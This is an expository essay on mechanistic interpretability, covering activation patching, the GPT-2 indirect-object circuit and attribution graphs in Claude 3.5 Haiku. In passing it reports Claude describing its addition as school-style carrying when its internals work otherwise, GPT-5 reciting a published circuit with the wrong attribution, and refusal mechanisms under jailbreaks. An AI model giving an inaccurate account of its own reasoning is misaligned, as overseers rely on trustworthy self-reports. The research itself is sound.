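# Exploratory Analysis and Causal Testing in Mechanistic Interpretability

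## What mechanistic interpretability claims, and two ways to support a claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets through many small automatic corrections. Engineers design this procedure but not the computation it produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts the mechanistic approach with behavioural evaluation, which treats the network as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs.

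Anyone with a network's weights can record and overwrite any number the network computes while producing an answer. Interpreting these numbers correctly is harder, because a pattern in them can suggest an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Researchers can support an explanation in two ways. In exploratory analysis, they study a network without a test fixed in advance, to find patterns and form hypotheses. In a causal test, they change the network's internals and check whether the output changes as a stated hypothesis predicts. Much of the field's work is exploratory, and far less of it goes on to a strict test.

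### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use as a specimen, the list has 768 entries. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer only ever adds to it:

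new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads running in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms what the stream already holds at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus one contribution from each head and each MLP. This lets researchers ask what any single component contributed. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way.

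At the end the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library, gives GPT-2 small a sentence about John and Mary at a store that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70 per cent, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5 per cent. The relative odds of two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits. A gap of *d* makes one token *e*^*d* times as probable as the other, which is about 15 times here. Researchers like to measure this logit difference because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

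A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent internally, such as "this text is Python code". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers frequently look for features in directions of the activation space instead. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections claimed to carry out a behaviour. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls both notions fuzzy, and usage varies. Barez and colleagues, for instance, require a feature's activation to both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Under that definition, anyone who calls something a feature is making a causal claim, which only an experiment can establish.

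### Presence, effect and role

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain layer of a language model "handles" refusal of harmful requests. This could mean that the layer contains information about whether the model will refuse, that the layer affects whether the model refuses, or that the layer performs a particular step, such as classifying the request as harmful and passing the result on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions, separating represented information from used information, and causal relevance from causal role.

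Researchers usually support a claim of presence with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain the weakness of this evidence with an analogy. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. A claim of effect requires an intervention, in which researchers change the component, hold the rest of the system's workings fixed, and see whether the output changes.

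A claim of role requires more, since one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the disruption does not show what the region itself does. A similar complication arises in neural networks, where later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation a component supposedly performs and to derive from it what an intervention should change, where, and what it should leave unchanged. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets one such test for attention heads,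 in which a researcher moves a head's activation into a matched prompt that asks for a different computation and checks whether the answer shifts towards the source prompt's computation by more than it does under matched controls.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to refusal. If researchers observe that activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If they intervene by overwriting the activations and the model's refusal rate changes, then the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It still may not be *the* refusal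 mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single activation altered, which they can't do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present. The answer to a counterfactual question depends on a model of what stays fixed, and they list as an open problem when interventions on activations coincide with counterfactual reasoning. Researchers can use observation to test whether something is present in a network and intervention to test whether it has an effect, but claims about its role don't fit neatly at either level. A claim that a component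 performs a step implies what would happen under many different changes, most of which nobody has made. The best researchers can do is choose interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe a case where one kind of claim holds and another does not. They trained small transformers to extract a digit. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the network must output ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*. (For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 0, the answer is 15.) The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder. The networks answered 99.83 per cent of held-out problems correctly, and linear probes recovered the algorithm's intermediate values from the activations at the position of the digit *D*. The share of variance explained was 1.00 for the power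 and 0.96 for the quotient. In one of the controls, however, the probes in some cases did nearly as well on the same networks before any training, which is a reason for caution about concluding that the networks follow the formula.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that attention carries from that position to the output with the information it carries on another problem, which differed only in *N*, only in *B* or only in *D*. The quotient depends on all three, so if this route carried the quotient, each kind of swap should have changed the answer. Swapping *N* or *B* never changed the answer, while swapping *D* produced the other problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. So although the quotient is present at the position and the position affects the output, this route carries only which digit to report. The networks might still use the quotient elsewhere. A wider search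 found mostly separate paths for *N*, *B* and *D* that meet late, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

A component can also affect a model's prediction even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the tokens covering the objects changed the prediction, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those tokens, but swapping their activations no longer affected the prediction.

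### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation with its activation on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a component's output is normally close to some large value, later layers have adapted to it, and a zero may disturb them for reasons unrelated to the information under study. Resampling ablation tends to keep the network closer to its normal states.

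Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input, and measures the effect on the output. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces where the network processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt traces where it processes the language.

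The TransformerLens tutorial shows how to score a patch. One of its clean prompts is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted version Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". The measure is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the other name. Averaged over eight prompts it comes to 3.55 on the clean runs. The corrupted prompts are the same eight sentences with partners exchanged, so their average is −3.55. The experimenter now runs the network on the corrupted prompts, patches in one clean activation, and computes

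score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the patched run gives a logit difference of 0, the score is (0 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, and Barez and colleagues warn that the score becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted values are close together.

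Even a score of 0.5 is ambiguous. It corresponds to a logit difference of 0, which means the network favours neither name. The patched component might supply half of what the network needs to prefer "Mary", or the patch might have broken the computation and left both names equally improbable. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the individual answers.

The direction of the patch also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two,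 restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

The distinction between exploring and confirming comes from statistics. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, John Tukey (1980) wrote that ideas come from earlier exploration "more often than from lightning strokes", and that finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. He described exploration as an attitude and a flexibility, not a bundle of techniques. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher starts with a question and carefully plans how to answer it.

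Researchers cannot test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Suppose none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small is involved in some behaviour. A researcher measures each head's effect on one batch of prompts and keeps every head whose result would arise by chance at most one time in twenty. About seven heads will pass. Measuring those seven again on the same prompts will give the same numbers, so it adds no evidence. On new prompts, each head again has a one in twenty chance of passing, so most of the seven will fail.

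Choices of prompt, metric and threshold create more opportunities for such accidents. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends that NLP researchers write down their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data, and mark each part of a study as exploratory or confirmatory. Statisticians call the opposite habit "hypothesizing after results are known". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that presenting an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one leads to overconfidence, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

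Some statisticians would rather drop the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, argues that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a model. Heer (2021), in *Exploratory Analysis and Its Malcontents*, discusses a comparison of exploratory analysts to detectives with hunches and confirmatory analysts to juries, and objects that most analysis lies between the two. These are good reasons not to classify techniques as exploratory or confirmatory, but a hypothesis still needs support beyond the observations that prompted it.

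Interpretability researchers routinely intervene on models while exploring. The tutorial's search patches the residual stream at each of 12 layers and 15 token positions, making 180 causal experiments, to see where effects turn up. Heimersheim and Nanda call this exploratory patching. In confirmatory patching, researchers start from a proposed circuit, replace everything outside it at once over a wide range of prompts, and check whether the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing is a well-known test of this kind. Both procedures involve intervention, but only confirmatory patching tests a stated hypothesis. Observation can also test a hypothesis, because a researcher's prediction that a probe will find some property in new text may turn out to be wrong.

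A few recent papers make the risk explicit. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models internally anticipate a later choice, fixed its predictors and thresholds, then ran its main evaluation once on a locked set of 293 usable pairs. Three comparisons failed, and the paper reports that the hypothesis was not met. Later analysis of other data led to a more precise hypothesis, which the paper proposes testing in a new study with a fresh test set. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses. The labels range from pre-registered tests to pilots with no decision rule, with intermediate categories such as a post hoc analysis whose rule for interpreting the result was written before the result came in. In one pre-registered test on variants of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, but the paper marks the outcome "unclear" because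 the threshold was 8.25.

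## Two case studies: a circuit in GPT-2 and traced computations in Claude

The sentences about John and Mary come from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A prompt introduces two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver of some object, and the model should finish the sentence with the other name. Two investigations of how GPT-2 small does this are easy to compare because they study the same behaviour in the same network with very different levels of rigour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the original study. Neel Nanda then wrote the TransformerLens tutorial as a fast replication, saying he would "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence. Because he already knew the published answer, his tutorial can show how much of a known circuit quick methods recover, but not how often they would mislead someone studying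 an unknown one.

### The quick route

The logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 3.55 across Nanda's eight prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Individual prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77.

Before experimenting, he writes down two ways a transformer might do the task once it has detected that "John" occurs twice. It might carry both names to the end of the sentence, where an MLP deletes the repeated one. Or an attention head might attend to the earlier names while some signal steers it away from the repeated one, so that it copies only "Mary". MLPs should contribute a lot directly to the output in the first case, whereas the direct contribution should come from attention heads in the second.

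Direct logit attribution can tell these apart. To obtain a token's logit, the network rescales the final residual vector and takes its dot product with a fixed vector for that token. The residual vector is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit difference is a sum too:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ_*c* (*o*_*c* / *s*) · (*u*_Mary − *u*_John)

Here *o*_*c* is the output of component *c* at the last position, *s* is the factor by which the network rescales the stream, and *u*_Mary and *u*_John are the fixed vectors for the two names. Each term is the part of the logit difference that one component supplies directly. (A constant term drops out of the average, because the prompts come in pairs in which each name is the right answer once.)

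Attention layers supply almost all of the difference, which favours the steering account. A handful of the 144 heads stand out. L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) supplies 2.99 on its own, and L9H6 also contributes a lot. L10H7 and L11H10 push towards the wrong name. Nanda was surprised by this and could not explain it.

Direct attribution misses any head whose output matters only because later heads use it. To find such heads, Nanda patches activations from clean runs into corrupted ones, starting with the residual stream and working down to single heads. Until layer 7, the information that determines the answer is at the second mention of the giver. In layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last word of the prompt. Patching single heads reveals the importance of three early heads (L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9) and a group of middle heads in layers 7 and 8. He then separately patches each head's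 attention pattern, which determines where the head takes information from, and its value vectors, which determine what information it takes. The middle heads affect the answer through their value vectors, while the early and late heads affect it through their attention patterns.

Nanda proposes a three-stage explanation of these results. In this explanation, early heads detect that a name has occurred before, middle heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, and late heads use it to avoid the repeated name, attend to the other one and copy it to the output. He calls this a "natural speculation" and checks it by looking at where the heads attend. The middle heads attend from the last word to the second "John", and the late heads attend to "Mary", as they should if the explanation is right.

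The story suggests that two of the early heads should attend from the second "John" to the first, but they attend to the word after the first "John". Nanda identifies them as induction heads, a type researchers already knew from repeated text. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. He confirms this by running the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where these heads show the same pattern. This is a better check than most in the tutorial because the random tokens have nothing to do with the sentences that prompted the idea.

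### The full study

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders, and 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

When a researcher patches a head in the ordinary way, everything downstream can change, so the result does not reveal which later component passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one route at a time. To find how a head *h* affects a receiver *r*, which may be the logits or an input of a later head, they

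1. run the network on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations;
2. rerun the original prompt with *h* set to its activation from the copy and every other head held at its original activation, and record what *r* would receive;
3. run the original prompt once more, overwrite only *r* with the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

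They started with the logits as the receiver and found the heads that affect them directly. They then made those heads the receivers and worked backwards to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The last column of the table shows how many heads Nanda had named before he looked at the paper's diagram.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role | Named by Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it | 0 |
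| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", detect the first | 1 |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by way of the previous token heads | 2 |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" | 4 |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to | 2 |
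| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working | 0 |

Nanda identified 11 of the 26 heads and got the stages in the right order. Most of what he missed has a small effect under normal conditions. The backup heads take on their role only after someone ablates the name movers, so a search of the intact network is likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to, regardless of the sentence. They took the network's internal vector for each name, passed it through each head's weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

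A more revealing experiment concerned the signal that the S-inhibition heads send. Nanda's story has them passing on information about the repeated name, which could mean the name itself ("avoid John") or its place in the sentence ("avoid the second word"). Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts in which the name, the place or both pointed elsewhere. The results fit a simple formula:

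logit difference ≈ 2.31 *P* + 0.99 *T*

*P* is 1 if the place signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's place. *T* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the network preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The place signal has more than twice the effect of the identity signal. The three-stage explanation was compatible with either signal, so distinguishing between them required interventions that changed each one separately.

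### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran it without the rest of the attention heads. They replaced each head outside the circuit with its average activation on prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated and keeps information about grammar. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*C*) the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally. A backslash means removal, so *C*∖*K* is the circuit without the heads in *K*. The three criteria are:

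- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*. The circuit and the model still perform alike after both lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in *C*, there is some subset *K* of the other heads for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Every head makes a difference in at least one situation.

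Completeness is needed because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful explanation. But if the researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, nothing is left of the explanation, while the model still answers correctly.

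The IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it preserved 87 per cent of the performance. Completeness is harder to measure, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no interpretation of them. The test of minimality had a low threshold, which some heads barely met: each head had to change the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in some situation. All of them did.

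A circuit can be more faithful than another and still be less complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Faithfulness scores also change with the details of the ablation, but the less complete circuit would have scored higher here even if the scores were perfectly stable. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search.

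All three scores are also measured with the MLPs running. When Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit explains what the attention heads contribute but not what the rest of the network does. They acknowledge this, and also that they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They write in the abstract that the criteria support the explanation but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

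### Later tests of the same circuit

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

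The same result counts against the paper's three-step summary of the algorithm: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. When both names occur twice, these steps leave no name to output, yet the model still preferred the right name about 77 per cent of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends this to prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice. A network that suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John". The list of heads could be accurate even if this summary of what they compute is too simple. Wang and colleagues noticed that on such prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

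Averages can hide bad cases, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. They compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. They did the same for two other published circuits, one that completes year ranges such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the answer must be greater than 32, and one that predicts the next parameter name in a program's documentation.

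| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Program documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit held up well, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The worst cases for IOI often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This explanation is itself a hypothesis from exploratory analysis. The dataset contained only eight objects, so there may be other failures of this kind.

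This test is harsher than the original. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the circuit was meant to explain only the choice between two names, so the divergence can be high even when the circuit gives the right name. The corrupted prompts could also differ in object and place as well as names, which disturbs more of the network. Even so, anyone using the circuit to predict the model's full output would be badly wrong on some ordinary sentences.

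The model's measured performance also depends on the choice of measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test bed, reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the paper's own prompts. The 99.3 per cent from 2022 is the share of prompts on which the model ranked the correct name above the other, so a prompt would count as a success even if the model's top prediction were "the".

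The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for automated researchers, because an AI system may recite the published circuit without having learned anything from an experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including head classes and numbers, and refers to "the canonical heads reported" in the literature. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues did it at Redwood Research.

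### Attribution graphs in Claude

The IOI study took a single narrow task and explained it in terms of whole attention heads. Larger components usually take part in many unrelated jobs, and it is hard to say what any of them does in general. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore swap some of the model's own components for ones that are easier to read. They do this with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive on any given token. At layer *k*, the transcoder reads the residual stream *x*_*k* and computes feature activations

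*a*_*k* = JumpReLU(*E*_*k* *x*_*k*)

where *E*_*k* is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the imitation of the MLP output at layer *l* is

*ŷ*_*l* = Σ_{*k* ≤ *l*} *D*_{*k*→*l*} *a*_*k*

where each *D* is another learned matrix. Training reduces the error of the imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at that time Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

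The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

Since the replacement makes mistakes, the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections force the output to match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The corrected version is useful because one feature now affects another linearly. If feature *s* has activation *a*_*s* and a connection of weight *w* to feature *t*, it contributes *a*_*s* × *w* to the input of *t*, and the input of *t*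 is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes most of the features. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a much smaller diagram.

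*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separate features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital. The Texas features and the say-a-capital features both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route and the shortcut operate in parallel.

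### Checking a graph by intervention

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses about Claude and test them in Claude itself. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a strong result, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer.

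Not every success of this kind is informative. The experimenters hold attention patterns fixed and overwrite the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that under these conditions a direct connection in the graph is "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the connection. Effects further along the chain are stronger evidence, and changes in the model's answer are the strongest. In the Dallas example, the change of answer to "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than the drop in the Texas features, which adds little.

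The experimenters also had some freedom in how to intervene. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they set features to negative multiples of their normal values. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to get a change in the predicted direction, and the published checks mostly concern direction.

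More systematic measurements gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a connection that looks strong in a graph usually is strong. They also disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

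Interventions on Claude's computation of 36 + 59 support the existence of a separate path for the last digit, but an explanation that fits one result fails to predict another. The graph shows Claude estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another, then combining the two into 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which looks as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers themselves warn against relying on the 9 + 9 explanation.

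### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they have tried. They based this figure on their own judgement rather than a test, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

The largest gap in the graphs is attention. They take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks B as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. This method would do poorly on IOI, where the interesting step is how the name movers come to attend to "Mary". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen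 and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

The transcoder's errors are another gap, because they appear in a graph as nodes with an effect but no explanation. When the model refused a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, and the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. By default, the graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature that another feature has switched off.

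Feature labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on sample texts. For example, they had mistaken a feature that detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that represents sums ending in 5. Few topics allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect labelling to be harder for something like refusal.

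The simplified diagrams also lack a faithfulness score like that of the IOI circuit. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the features in a diagram are enough to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. Readers can check whether the features shown have the claimed effects, but they have no measure of how much of the behaviour those features account for.

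### From one case to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", and a single well-tested case is enough to support a claim of existence. In one example, they tested whether a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Similar interventions at other positions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme in this case, even if it doesn't plan in others.

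Finding out how often a model plans requires a sample of poems. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a chosen word in 25 randomly selected poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time, so the features can steer many poems. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. They cannot tell whether the model did not plan the others or the transcoder lacked the right features.

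Generalising to other models requires new work as well. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to the model organisms of biology, which researchers study to learn about other species too. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same network, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer. Some of those heads did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets others make attribution graphs for models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

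Case studies are weakest as evidence that a mechanism is absent. Wang and colleagues studied one small network closely and still missed whatever causes the large gaps in their completeness test. Lindsey and colleagues say that if a safety audit using their method found nothing worrying in a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed a problem.

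## Arguments for exploring before testing

When Nanda replicated the John and Mary study, he already knew which attention heads to expect. Researchers studying an unfamiliar network don't know what to expect, and *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, treats this as the main reason to explore first. Olah and Jermyn want qualitative results, such as a striking picture of what a neuron responds to, to have the same standing as measurements.

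### Hypotheses, statistics and metrics

A mature science has few serious hypotheses to compare. Physicists can design a gravitational wave experiment to decide between general relativity and one named rival, and may need only a single number to do so. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines. Nobody had yet thought of nuclear physics as an explanation, so comparing the existing explanations could not have found the right answer. They think interpretability is in a similar position, since researchers still disagree about whether "features" are a sensible way to describe a network.

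The case for exploring first is a good argument about where hypotheses come from, but researchers still need to test the hypotheses they already have. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, calculated that a Sun made of burning coal would last only a few thousand years, and they rejected coal as the source of its heat long before they had a better explanation.

The essay's second argument is that summary statistics can hide differences in the data. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets, known as Anscombe's quartet, with almost exactly the same means, spread and correlation (0.82). When plotted, one is a noisy straight line, another is a smooth curve, a third is a perfect line with one stray point, and in the fourth a single stray point produces the whole correlation. In interpretability, the 13-head IOI circuit similarly had a better faithfulness score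 than the other IOI circuit, although it left out the backup heads.

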